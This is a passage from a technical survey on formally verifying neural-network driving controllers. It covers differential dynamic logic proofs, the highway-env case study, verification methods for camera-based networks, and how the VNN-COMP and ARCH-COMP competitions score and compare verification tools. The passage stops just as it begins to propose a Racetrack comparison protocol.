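- If the car holds its speed, it uses up at most $0.5\,v$ metres before its next decision. The rule required that much extra room, so the condition is still true afterwards.

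Each decision leaves the car in a state where the same argument applies, so the argument covers any number of decisions. Mathematicians call a condition that stays true after every step an invariant.

Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for such arguments. It can describe choices, checks and continuous motion in a single formula, here roughly

$$d > \frac{v^2}{12} \;\rightarrow\; [(\text{choose};\ \text{move})^*]\; d > 0.$$

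The star means "any number of times" and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". The formula means that if the car is initially able to stop and always chooses from the envelope, it never hits the obstacle. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks every step of the proof.

The remaining question is whether there is any state with $d > v^2/12$ in which the network makes a choice outside the envelope. This question is about single decisions, so it involves one copy of the network and no motion. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) introduced VerSAILLE, a method that derives this question from the logical proof, in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*. They showed that if no such state exists, the guarantee for the envelope also holds for the network.

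Most network verifiers accept only linear conditions, so they can't handle the term $v^2$. Teuber and colleagues first enclose the curve between straight segments and use an ordinary verifier to find regions that may contain a violation. Within each region a ReLU network is linear, so an exact solver can then decide whether the violation is real. On a cruise-control problem, the procedure took 47 to 300 seconds, depending on the network and the segments. The largest network they verified had 270 ReLU units.

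The check is stricter than reachability analysis because the network has to choose correctly in every state from which the car could still stop, including states the car would never reach under the network's control. The policy on the one-lane road was provably safe from its permitted starts, but it would fail this check because it would drive into the wall, though only from a cell it never enters.

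### The highway case study

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) applied the method to a case study set for the ABZ 2025 conference. The organisers supplied a written specification, the simulator highway-env and some trained networks. The paper covers the single-lane version, in which a network chooses whether to brake, hold its speed or accelerate, and must avoid hitting the car in front.

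Their model lets the front car do anything within its physical limits, including an emergency stop at any moment. The car controlled by the network reacts after at most $T$ seconds and may not have its full braking power. Since the front car also needs distance to stop, the required gap is smaller than for a fixed obstacle. If both cars drive at 30 m/s and brake at 6 m/s², a reaction time of 0.5 seconds requires a gap of 15 metres, plus a car's length because the model treats cars as points. If the front car can brake at 8 m/s², the gap rises to about 34 metres. Prebet and colleagues proved in KeYmaera X that their envelope prevents collisions for all time and for any values of these limits.

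Prebet and colleagues could not apply the proof to the supplied networks, because the actions had a different meaning in the simulator. In the specification, "brake" always slows a moving car. In the simulator's configuration, it lowered a target speed by 5, and a simple controller then adjusted the car's speed toward that target. A car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 would speed up to 15 when told to "brake". They therefore switched the simulator to direct braking and acceleration and trained their own network.

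The verifier took 3.6 hours to list 14,917 regions of states in which this network broke the rules. The researchers then ran the simulator from one state in each region. With the simulator's usual front car, 538 of these runs ended in a crash, and braking would have prevented all 538 crashes. When the front car made an emergency stop instead, 3,593 runs ended in a crash.

Yet Prebet and colleagues report that their networks drove flawlessly in the simulations they were made for. Both findings can be true because the verifier searches directly for bad states, which ordinary runs may rarely reach. When the traffic was changed so that the front car braked hard, and the network's car had only its weakest permitted brakes, the first network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs, although it could have stopped safely from every starting state.

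They trace the failures to three design choices in the simulator:

- Its front cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that researchers developed to study traffic jams. These cars very rarely brake hard, so the network had little opportunity to learn how to respond.
- The network's car always had full braking power in training, whereas the specification allows for less.
- Training runs seem to have begun from only a small part of the permitted starting conditions.

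Prebet and colleagues trained a second network differently. They started 80% of the training runs in states from which the car could stop safely, and gave other cars a 15% chance of beginning an emergency stop at each decision. They also fixed the braking power at 5 m/s² and reduced the network to two layers of 16 units to make verification easier. In 1,000 test runs where the car in front braked hard, the car it controlled never crashed.

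| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Cars in the verified situations | 2 | 2 to 5 |
| Time for verification | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Regions with rule violations | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes found with the usual front car | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes found with a braking front car | 3,593 | 8,713 |

The verifier searched a larger range of situations for the second network, so the higher crash counts do not show that this network was worse. But the remaining violations suggest that the simulator's traffic and starting conditions were not the only problem. The network may also have been too small, or trained too briefly, to learn the rule everywhere.

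Prebet and colleagues also tested two safeguards on the first network. One replaces any choice outside the envelope with braking, and the other picks the network's highest-ranked choice within the envelope. Each reduced the crashes with a braking front car from 996 in 1,000 runs to none. They had to loosen the second safeguard's checks. The simulator departed from the model so often, for example by sometimes producing speeds outside the permitted range, that the safeguard would otherwise have been inactive most of the time.

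Some of the crashes found for the second network seemed to contradict the proof, because the car crashed even when it made an emergency stop instead of following the network. This happened in 181 cases with the usual front car and 40 with the braking one. The simulator's time steps caused these crashes. With ten steps per second, Euler's method makes a car braking from 20 m/s at 5 m/s² stop after 41 metres instead of the exact 40. When Prebet and colleagues used finer steps, these crashes disappeared, but nearly all the crashes under the network's own control remained.

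They conclude that highway-env, as it stands, is not a reliable basis for training safe driving networks. However, they also question their assumption that the model was right and the simulator wrong. They had changed the network's actions to fit the model, and they ask whether they should instead have built a different model around the simulator's target speeds. They defend their choice on the grounds that the written specification describes direct braking, but note that other projects may have no such document.

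## Verifying networks that drive from camera images

In the proofs above, the network receives the car's exact position and speed. A network that drives from a camera receives only an image, which depends on the car's state $s$ and on everything else in view, such as the light, the weather and the wear on the road markings. If $e$ stands for all of that, one step of the drive is

$$s' = f\big(s,\ \pi(P(s, e))\big),$$

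where $P$ is the camera, $\pi$ the network and $f$ the car's motion. On Racetrack, $P$ simply passes on the state, along with some distances that follow from it. Nobody can write down $P$ for a real camera. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, give the example of a network that has to recognise a car five metres ahead. No program can check "every image of a car five metres ahead", because those images also depend on what the car looks like, the weather and whatever else is on the road.

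This missing definition is a more fundamental problem than the number of pixels, because a proof covers only the set of images that researchers define. Some have defined this set as slightly altered versions of a recorded frame, blends of two recorded conditions, or every image a generative model can produce. Others leave out the images and model only the network's error rate.

### Small changes to one frame

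Most tests of network verifiers start from a recorded frame $x_0$ and let every pixel change by up to $\varepsilon$. The property to prove is local robustness, which means that no such change moves any output by more than $\delta$:

$$\max_i |x_i - x_{0,i}| \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \max_j |N_j(x) - N_j(x_0)| \le \delta.$$

In *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024), Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues tried to build a network with this property at Maynooth University. They took 385 images with the camera of a JetBot, a small wheeled robot, on a road made of Lego plates. Their network has about 234,000 weights and constants. It takes a greyscale image of 112 by 112 pixels and outputs the coordinates of the centre of the track.

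They trained one version normally and another with differentiable logic, which turns a logical condition into a number that training can improve. In the variant they used, every statement has a truth value between 0 and 1, "A and B" takes the smaller of the two values, and "A or B" takes the larger. During training, the program searches for the small change to an image that violates the condition most. It then adds a penalty to the ordinary prediction error:

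$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{error}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{logic}}.$$

The network trained this way satisfied the condition much more often. That isn't a proof, because the search may miss the worst change.

The attempt to prove robustness failed. Two verifiers could not process the network because they did not support all of its layers, a third stopped with an error, and a fourth gave an inconclusive result. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, would have had to be modified because it was not suited to networks that output coordinates instead of a category. A Matlab toolbox did return bounds, shown here for the horizontal position of the track's centre.

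| Allowed change per pixel | Normal training | Training with logic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9 to 107 | 8 to 107 |
| 0.01 | 1 to 112 | 1 to 112 |

The image is only 112 pixels wide, so these bounds are almost uninformative. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a change of 0.001 is a quarter of one step on the usual 256-level grey scale, too small to store in an ordinary image file. The toolbox over-approximates the network's outputs, so the bounds can be wide even if the real outputs barely move. Bukhari and colleagues nevertheless take the wide bounds as a sign that the network is sensitive to small changes.

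Even a successful proof would have covered only the output for a single frame. It would have shown that the network gives nearly the same answer for similar images, but not that the answer is right or that the robot stays on the road. Allowing larger pixel changes doesn't solve this. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) points out that a range wide enough to include the same road at night also includes images no camera could take.

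### Between two recorded conditions

Ghalan and colleagues therefore limit the changes to those that a particular condition causes. In the CARLA simulator, they rendered the view from the same camera position twice, for example in clear weather and in fog, and blended the two images:

$$x(s) = x_{\text{clear}} + s\,(x_{\text{fog}} - x_{\text{clear}}), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1.$$

The verifier now has one unknown, the strength $s$, instead of thousands of independent pixels. It splits the range of $s$ into 16 intervals and computes linear bounds on the network's steering for each interval.

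Two of the four networks were trained for a highway and two for a city road with tighter bends. For each road, one network learned only from clear images, and the other also learned from images showing fog, night and low sun. The networks have between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU units. They control only the steering, while the car keeps a constant speed of 20 mph.

To decide how much steering error is acceptable, Ghalan and colleagues start from the 0.67 metres of free space on each side of the car. A constant steering error $\Delta\delta$ moves the car sideways by about

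$$y = \frac{v^2 T^2}{2L}\,\Delta\delta$$

in $T$ seconds, where $v$ is the speed and $L$ the distance between the axles. With $T = 1.85$ seconds, an error of 0.84° uses up all the free space. The verifier bounds how far a condition can push the steering away from the network's own choice in clear weather, on average over the route, and compares the result with this limit. They average because brief errors in opposite directions also tend to cancel on the road. When they used the worst single frame instead, the method rejected networks that drove well.

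They also drove every network through every condition at full strength. The table leaves out clear weather, where the deviation is zero by definition.

| Test drive and proof | Highway | City road |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed in lane, proved within the limit | 4 | 1 |
| Stayed in lane, not proved | 0 | 2 |
| Left the lane, not proved | 2 | 3 |
| Left the lane, proved within the limit | 0 | 0 |

The perfect agreement on the highway is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ghalan and colleagues chose both the averaging and the value of $T$ from the highway drives, although the highway results stay the same over a fairly wide range of $T$. They used the same $T$ on the city road, where the proof and the drive agreed in four of six cases. In the only city case that was proved, the car used up its entire margin during the test drive.

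The two disagreements arose because the verifier allows the strength of the fog or darkness to differ between camera positions. The city route has 133 positions, so even ten strengths at each give $10^{133}$ combinations. The worst combinations raise the average steering error to about 1.2 times the limit. The network does produce these errors, but only when the fog or darkness changes sharply about every 14 metres. When the strength is the same along the whole route, the network stays within the limit.

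The method's main promise is to find failures in conditions between those that testers drive. For the city network trained only on clear images, the average steering error at full strength was 0.69 of the limit in fog and 0.37 in low sun, so a check at full strength alone would have passed both. The error peaked at intermediate strengths, reaching 1.01 times the limit at 41% fog and 1.87 times at 60% low sun. These peaks cannot explain why the car left its lane in both conditions, as Ghalan and colleagues say they do, because it left its lane at full strength, where the average error was within the limit. Errors to the left and right may have cancelled in the average, hiding one large enough to take the car out of its lane, or the car may have drifted to positions from which nobody had recorded images.

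Nobody has yet driven in the intermediate conditions, and a blend differs from thinner fog. Suppose thick fog lets through 80% of the light from a nearby lane marking and 10% from a distant one. By the standard formula for fog, fog half as dense lets through 89% and 32%. A half-strength blend corresponds to 90% and 55%, which makes the distant road much too clear.

The proof bounds the average steering error only at recorded positions. If the car is half a metre off its usual line, the camera produces an image that the proof doesn't cover. The verifier also measures every deviation from the network's own steering in clear weather, and that steering could itself be wrong.

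### Regions in a latent space

A generative model can describe more kinds of variation than a blend of two images. Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, use a variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, its latent code, and the decoder rebuilds the image from the code. They trained it on greyscale images of 80 by 64 pixels from a CARLA track, with codes of eight numbers. Their method, SEVIN, then works as follows:

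1. It groups the images by steering command, for example all right turns between 0.1 and 0.4.
2. It encodes each group, keeps the codes near the group's average, and draws the smallest convex shape around them.
3. It places the decoder $D$ in front of the steering network $F$. The combined network $H(z) = F(D(z))$ turns eight numbers into a steering command.
4. The verifier α,β-CROWN checks whether the command stays within the group's range for every code in the shape.

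The two steering networks tested, NvidiaNet and ResNet18, have about 250,000 and 11 million weights in their standard forms. Two of the five properties require the network to steer in the correct direction, and the other three require its steering to stay within a narrower range. Both networks satisfied all five on ordinary images, and each proof took less than a second.

Parameshwaran and Wang then trained new autoencoders on images with altered brightness or motion blur. With brightness up to 20% above or below normal, NvidiaNet no longer satisfied the property for right turns between 0.1 and 0.4. ResNet18 satisfied all five properties up to 40% and failed two at 50%. The results for motion blur are unclear because ResNet18 failed at the strongest level according to the paper's text but passed every test according to its table.

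Verifying two of the properties directly on the pixels took 3 to 5 seconds per property, about 7 to 11 times as long as the latent method. But the two methods cover different sets of images, so the latent method may be faster partly because the problem is easier. Both methods bound only a single steering output and don't model how the car moves.

### Does a latent space make the proof interpretable?

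Parameshwaran and Wang call verification interpretable if people can understand how the property, the inputs and the outputs are related. SEVIN partly achieves this, since every region has a readable label such as "steer right". But none of the eight numbers in a code has a known meaning, such as brightness or distance from the edge of the lane, so an engineer can't tell from a region's corners which roads or lighting conditions it contains. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) makes the same objection to the latent codes of most world models, networks that learn to generate observations of an environment, such as camera images.

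The labels may also be partly circular, because the formal definition of a group is the set of images for which the network under test already steers within the range. If the program uses this definition, the proof shows only that the network also steers within it for the codes in between. The method further assumes that an image decoded from a point between two right turns shows a right turn, which need not be true.

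The guarantee covers only images that the decoder can produce. If none of the training images show roadworks, there is probably no code for roadworks, so the proof doesn't cover them. The guarantee extends to a real image $x$ of a familiar scene if the code of $x$ lies inside the verified region and the network's steering on $x$ differs by at most a known amount $\eta$ from its steering on the image rebuilt from that code. For example, if the steering commands for the rebuilt images are proven to lie between $0.1 + \eta$ and $0.4 - \eta$, the command for $x$ must lie between 0.1 and 0.4.

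Neither condition is certain to hold. Parameshwaran and Wang aim for a difference of about 1%, but they can measure it only on images they have. The region may also leave out most of the group, because their formula includes only codes within two standard deviations of the average. That range covers about 95% of a bell-shaped distribution in one dimension, but only about 14% in eight dimensions if the codes spread equally in every direction. They enlarge the region slightly, but probably not enough to make up for this.

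A latent space makes the proof faster and gives its regions readable names, but it doesn't show under which conditions the network is safe.

### Generated images inside the loop

Akinwande and colleagues address part of this problem by using physical quantities, such as the lighting, instead of the unnamed numbers, and giving each quantity a stated range. Their generator produces an image from these quantities and the car's state, so it can replace the camera in the closed loop, and reachability analysis can then cover the whole drive.

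They applied it to a car that has to brake for a stationary obstacle. The car makes 20 decisions per second from CARLA images of 32 by 32 pixels. It starts at most 60 metres from the obstacle, at a speed of at most 30 m/s, and they divided this range of distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. Cai and colleagues had analysed the same task using a generative adversarial network (GAN), an image generator whose variation comes from random numbers with no physical meaning.

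| Image generator | Analysis | Proved safe | Can crash | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, greyscale | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| GAN, greyscale | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Physical quantities, colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

Most of the cells where the car can crash provide little information about the network, because even full braking could not prevent the crash. Full braking slows the car at 7.9 m/s², so it needs 57 metres to stop from 30 m/s. By this calculation, the car starts too close to stop in about 32% of all cases.

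Deciding every cell for the GAN took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. The colour analysis had run for 550 hours, and nearly all the cells it left undecided were ones it had not yet reached. To make verification feasible, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the benchmark's original image-reading network with a simpler one that was less than half as accurate at estimating distances.

These proofs cover a complete drive of about 12 seconds, but only with generated images. The analysis lets the lighting change freely from one step to the next, so it includes flickering that would never occur. This can cause false alarms but not false proofs. Errors in the image generator are more serious because they can hide a real crash. Akinwande and colleagues measured the generator's accuracy on simulated frames, but they have no formal guarantee relating its images to those from a real camera.

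*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) removes the additional inputs, so its generator draws exactly one image for each state. This makes the computed sets much narrower, but the proof no longer covers variation in light or weather. On the paper's own version of the braking task, 56% of the starting states were still undecided after 800 seconds. In tests on smaller sets of starting states, the generator and the network together caused on average 78% of the excess width of the computed sets, and the equations of motion caused the rest.

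### Modelling the errors instead of the images

If the network only estimates the car's position and a separate controller does the steering, researchers don't need to describe the images at all. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, count how often the network gives each answer in each state. If $C(s, y)$ is the number of test images from state $s$ for which it answers $y$, the model assumes that it gives this answer with probability

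$$\alpha(y \mid s) = \frac{C(s, y)}{\sum_{y'} C(s, y')}.$$

Together with the controller and the rules of motion, these probabilities form a Markov chain like the one in Racetrack, except that the noise comes from the network's errors instead of a slippery road. The method works for networks of any size because it uses only their outputs.

Watson and colleagues' main example is TaxiNet, a 24-layer network that Boeing developed to keep an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. It estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading from a camera image, and Watson and colleagues reduce these to five positions and three headings. TaxiNet got the heading right for 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones. For one group of dark images, taken 1.6 to 4.8 metres to one side of the centreline, it gave the correct position and heading 125 times and placed the aircraft on the centreline at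 least 968 times. When TaxiNet wrongly places the aircraft on the centreline, the controller receives no position error to correct.

Because of this difference, they build a separate chain for each kind of lighting and combine them. A scenario is a fixed number of steps, here 20, under one kind of lighting. For each starting state, a vector $b$ holds the probability of an error during the scenario, and a matrix $A$ holds the probabilities of ending it in each of the other states. The error probabilities for two scenarios in a row are $b_1 + A_1 b_2$, so the program analyses each scenario once and can then combine them in any order. The table shows the highest probability of leaving the permitted area if the aircraft has at least a 90% chance of starting on the centreline and facing along it.

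| Lighting | Error probability |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3% |
| Bright, then dark | 32% |
| Dark, then bright | 37% |
| Dark, then dark | 55% |
| One model for all images | 31% |

A single model for all images would hide the fact that the system works fairly well in bright light and badly in the dark.

Watson and colleagues also derive a bound for sequences whose order and length are unknown. They look for a condition on the starting states that still holds after every scenario. If each scenario causes an error with probability at most $\varepsilon$, a sequence of $k$ scenarios causes one with probability at most $1 - (1-\varepsilon)^k$. For any mixture of bright and dark scenarios, they obtain $\varepsilon = 0.306$, which gives a bound of 52% after two scenarios and 84% after five. The bound holds for every order but is usually too high for any particular order.

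The second example is a model of F1Tenth racing in which a car moves on a grid with eight possible headings. Its network has two hidden layers of 128 units and uses 21 simulated laser distances, not camera images. A run fails if the car hits the edge of the track or takes too long to complete a segment. When the car started from a favourable position, the worst-case failure probability was 34% for four left turns in a row, 7% for four right turns and zero for four straights. The model assumes that the controller always has correct information about which kind of segment the car is on.

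These results bound the probability of failure over a whole drive, which neither the Lego experiment nor the steering proofs did. But they are calculated as if the measured error rates were exact. The rate of zero for straights means the network made no dangerous mistakes on the test data, which contained 1,000 simulated observations per state. A mistake that never occurs in 1,000 trials can still have a probability of 0.3%. Watson and colleagues advise taking the computed probabilities "with a grain of salt", because their models are so abstract.

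The model also draws an independent error at every step, whereas real camera errors tend to persist. Suppose the network misreads 10% of images, and the car leaves the road after five misreadings in a row. If the errors are independent, any given five steps have a one in 100,000 chance of causing this. If a low sun causes the errors and stays in view for several seconds, the chance can be close to one in ten. Researchers can't distinguish these cases using separate test images, so they would have to measure the errors on continuous recordings of drives.

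## Comparing verification methods on equal terms

Baier and colleagues proposed Racetrack partly so that different groups could analyse the same model. But groups that use it can still get results that aren't comparable, because they use their methods to answer different questions.

| Method | What it needs | What it answers | What a failure to answer means | What limits its size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
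| DSMC | A model or simulator that runs, and the network's outputs | How likely is a crash from this starting state? | Too few runs for a precise estimate; a crash that never appeared is still possible | Rare crashes and many starting states |
| Exhaustive model checking | Every state and probability, and the network's outputs | What is the crash probability from every state? | The computer ran out of time or memory | Number of states |
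| Neuro-aware program analysis | The program's code and the network's weights | Can the car crash, or fail to arrive, within a fixed number of moves? | The crash may be real or a false alarm | Precision lost with every move |
| Policy predicate abstraction | A formal model and the network's weights | Can the car ever reach an unsafe state from these starts? (A newer version bounds the probability.) | The tool ran out of time or memory | Width of the layers and number of predicates |
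| Reachability analysis | Equations of motion and the network's weights | Do all cars from these starts avoid or reach a region in time? | The violation may be real or a false alarm | Length of the drive and size of the starting set |

Suppose a car starting from some cell crashes once in a million runs. DSMC with 18,445 runs has a 98% chance of seeing no crash. Exhaustive model checking returns a crash probability of 0.000001. The program analysis can't prove the cell safe, and the yes-or-no version of predicate abstraction finds a path to a crash. All four results are correct, so a count of "safe cells" would mostly reflect each method's definition of safe.

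The methods' requirements also limit which ones can be used. Three of the five need the network's weights, which a manufacturer may keep secret. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* adds that most of the techniques for speeding up predicate abstraction work only for ReLU networks.

### Two studies named Racetrack

The DSMC study by Gros and colleagues and the program analysis by Christakis and colleagues used the same three maps, but much else differed.

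| | DSMC | Program analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Network inputs | 15 | 14 |
| Noise | Every action fails with a probability of normally 20% | An action may or may not fail, with no probability attached |
| Noise near walls | Same as elsewhere | None within three cells of a wall, in the main results |
| Length of a drive | Up to 10,000 steps | Up to 50 steps |
| Result for each cell | Estimated crash and goal probabilities | Arrival proved, only a crash ruled out, or neither |

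Because the inputs differ, the two groups analysed different networks. If one group finds a dangerous corner and the other doesn't, the difference may be due to the networks rather than the methods.

The noise near walls makes an even larger difference. Christakis and colleagues, whose program analysis allows hardly any noise on Ring, proved that the car reaches the goal from about 70% of the cells. Gros and colleagues estimated crash probabilities above 0.5 over significant parts of the same map. These results don't contradict each other, and they don't show that Christakis and colleagues' network drives better.

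The two studies' success rates can't be compared because their step limits differ. A car that needs 60 steps to reach the goal succeeds in the DSMC study but fails in the program analysis. If a car circles for 50 steps and then hits a wall, only the DSMC study counts a crash.

The missing probabilities are easier to reconcile, because a car whose actions fail with any probability above 0 and below 1 has exactly the same possible runs as a car whose actions may or may not fail. One model can therefore serve both methods. If both use the same network, rule near walls and step limit, the car can never crash in a sampled run that starts from a cell the program analysis has proved safe. Any such crash would mean there is an error in the analyser, the simulator or the translation between them.

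### Standard rules for single decisions

Two yearly competitions have made such comparisons routine. VNN-COMP tests tools on a network by itself, and a category of ARCH-COMP tests them on a network that controls a moving system.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the latest rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The network is in ONNX, a common file format, and the property is in VNN-LIB, a language for defining violations. A tool either returns an input that causes a violation or proves that none exists. All tools run on rented computers of equal cost.

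The first version of VNN-LIB had no well-defined grammar, so each team wrote its own program to read the files, and the tools accepted slightly different versions of the language. Version 2.0, new in 2026, has a formal grammar and allows nonlinear conditions.

A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and no answer scores 0. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if it is right more than $150/160$, or about 94%, of the time. The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. An instance is therefore worth about 8 points in a control systems benchmark with 12 instances, but less than 0.1 in a text benchmark with 1,080.

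The scoring rules have changed. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) describes a smaller penalty of 100 points and a bonus for the fastest tools. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that they dropped the bonus.

The verifier α,β-CROWN won in both 2025 and 2026. Vibecheck came second in 2026. Researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. NeuralSAT fell from second to fourth. On the text benchmark it gave 963 correct answers, but 86 penalised ones reduced its score to zero. It would have come third if it had left blank the answers that were penalised on that benchmark and one other.

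The table shows the 2026 results that are closest to driving and control.

| Benchmark | Instances | Most solved by one tool | Tools that solved this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 186 | 186 | 3 |
| Taxiing aircraft | 60 | 60 | 9 |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 12 | 12 | 3 |
| Stability of a quadrotor | 80 | 80 | 2 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 50 | 50 | 1 |
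| Distance to a car in generated images | 21 | 20 | 2 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 45 | 36 | 1 |

Some ACAS Xu instances originally took days or never finished, but three tools now solve every one in under two minutes. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 hidden units, more than twice as many as the standard Racetrack network, so the same tools should be able to answer questions about a single Racetrack decision. Traffic sign networks remain hard to verify. The tools found violations in all 36 instances that were solved, and no tool proved that a network classifies even one sign correctly under small changes to its image.

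### Standard rules for whole drives

VNN-COMP doesn't cover whole drives, and relatively few verification methods do. In Marzari and colleagues' overview table, only three methods analyze more than one step.

ARCH-COMP is less formal. Its organisers run all the tools on the same computer but deliberately don't rank them. The properties come in a plain text file because no standard format exists yet. Four tools took part in 2026. Sasaki and colleagues reused the 12 benchmarks from 2025, which Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) cover in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*. The table gives the time in seconds for each proof on the benchmarks with ground vehicles. A dash means the tool reported no proof.

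| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Unicycle car | 8.0 | 10.5 | – | 7.1 |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard training | 412 | 135 | – | – |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, robust training | 2.3 | 22.5 | 32.6 | 7.6 |

In the cruise control benchmark, the car has to keep a safe distance for five seconds after the car ahead starts to brake. In the robot benchmark, the robot has to pass an obstacle and reach its goal after six seconds. The robot's two networks have the same shape, but the developers trained the robust one on sets of states instead of single states. This made CORA's proof about 180 times as fast. CROWN-Reach was three times as fast as CORA on the network trained on single states but ten times slower on the robust one, so a comparison on only one network could have favoured either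 tool.

Even in this comparison, the tools didn't always analyse the same system. In the benchmarks, the network chooses a new action at fixed intervals, but immrax assumes that it reacts continuously. For a pendulum, immrax reported a violation where the other three tools proved the property. Both results can be correct because they concern different systems. For a benchmark on controlling a body's rotation, the report's table lists a violation for immrax, but its text lists a proof.

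The tools' developers also recorded partial results differently. CORA's table has a tick for balancing a pole on a cart, with a note that the starting range was only 40% as wide in each of four dimensions, which is under 3% of the original volume. JuliaReach also proved the quadrotor safe from a smaller starting set, but its developers entered the original problem as "unknown". Counting ticks would therefore give CORA more credit for the same kind of result.

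Running times alone don't show how tight the computed sets are. *Verse* (2026) compares tools by the diagonal of the smallest upright box around each set, because the tools store their sets in different shapes. The diagonal is easy to compute for all of them, but it mixes metres with radians. It also doesn't account for the corners of the box that a slanted set leaves out.

In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande and colleagues reran the 2025 benchmarks with motion in discrete steps, which required modifying two of the tools. They point out that a few of the official properties are false, and use those instances only to compare speed and tightness. Crash probabilities belong to a separate competition category for stochastic models, and its *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025) includes an autonomous vehicle benchmark.

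### Easy and one-sided benchmarks

A benchmark no longer separates the best tools once they all solve it, as nine tools did with the taxiing aircraft benchmark. To detect such benchmarks, one of the VNN-COMP organisers entered SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for a counterexample and then tries standard bounds. It solved 149 of 150 instances in a malware benchmark, so that benchmark is little use for comparing advanced methods.

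A benchmark can also be one-sided. In one variant of ACAS Xu, all 50 properties were false, so a tool needed only to find counterexamples. A benchmark on vision transformers, a type of image network, had the opposite problem. Its proposers had removed nearly all instances with counterexamples, so a program that always answered "holds" could get full marks. ACT, which came tenth overall, answered "holds" on all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN did so on only 123. ACT may be exceptionally good at this task or it may be wrong, and we can't tell which from the benchmark. Because of the scaling, ACT's result also cut α,β-CROWN's score on this benchmark from 100 to 61.5.

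Some benchmarks suit one tool by design. James Ferlez proposed a set of networks with a special lattice structure and co-developed FastBATLLNN, a tool that works only on such networks. That advantage had disappeared by 2026, when five general tools solved the whole set.

The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 main benchmarks in 2026, but this gave its tool no obvious advantage, since the tool scored 100 on each of the other 17 and lost points only on three of the team's own. The team's choice of instances could still have affected the comparison, because it removed those that a basic version of its method could solve, and another method might find different instances easy. Several organisers also develop competing tools, although they publish the results and scoring scripts so that others can check them.

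### When a proof is wrong

A verifier can have bugs, and it also has to deal with rounding. Most networks use single-precision numbers, which have about seven significant digits, so 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer works from left to right, and 1 if it subtracts the large numbers first. Each unit of a network adds up many products, and the order of addition can differ between processors and software libraries.

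Suppose a Racetrack network, computed in exact arithmetic, gives "brake" a value 0.000001 higher than "no change", and both values are near 90. Neighbouring single-precision numbers in that range are about 0.000008 apart, so rounding can reverse the order. A proof that the car brakes would be correct for the mathematical network, but the real program might not brake. Rounding inside the verifier can also make a bound slightly too tight and so "prove" something false. To prevent this, a verifier can round lower bounds down and upper bounds up. It can also require a minimum gap between the values of the best two actions.

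Rounding complicates counterexamples too. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample if it met the conditions to within a small tolerance, so two tools could give opposite answers and both be marked correct, one for proving the exact property and the other for finding a near miss. Since 2026, the input must satisfy its conditions exactly, and the organisers recompute the output with a fixed version of the software. If the output misses its conditions by at most 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its points, but the counterexample no longer counts against a tool that answered "holds".

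The cruise control results seem to include such a case. Of the 50 instances, α,β-CROWN returned "holds" on 34, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported violations on 17. These add up to 51, so α,β-CROWN must disagree with each of the other two tools on at least one instance, yet no tool received a penalty. A counterexample within the tolerance would explain this.

In 2026, eight of the 13 tools, including α,β-CROWN, received at least one penalty. A penalty doesn't always mean a false proof. For example, Agate received 955 penalties, which its developer blames on a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples.

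A tool's lack of penalties is weak evidence that it is sound, because the organisers usually don't know the true answer. They can penalise a false "holds" only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox answers "holds" based on samples, a method its developer calls unsound. It still got full marks on the taxiing aircraft, but two wrong answers reduced its score on the generated car images to zero.

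Two benchmarks use problems whose answers were chosen in advance, so a verifier's answers can be checked against them. SAT ReLU consists of networks built from 100 logic puzzles, half of which have a solution. SoundnessBench has counterexamples placed where the usual search methods struggle to find them. On SoundnessBench, α,β-CROWN gave 59 correct answers to Vibecheck's 53 but missed first place because of one penalty. In the longer term, the competition's organisers want every claim that a property holds to come with a proof that a separate program can check.

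### A protocol for Racetrack

On a small track, a program can work out the true answer for every cell, which few other driving benchmarks allow. A fair comparison could proceed as follows:

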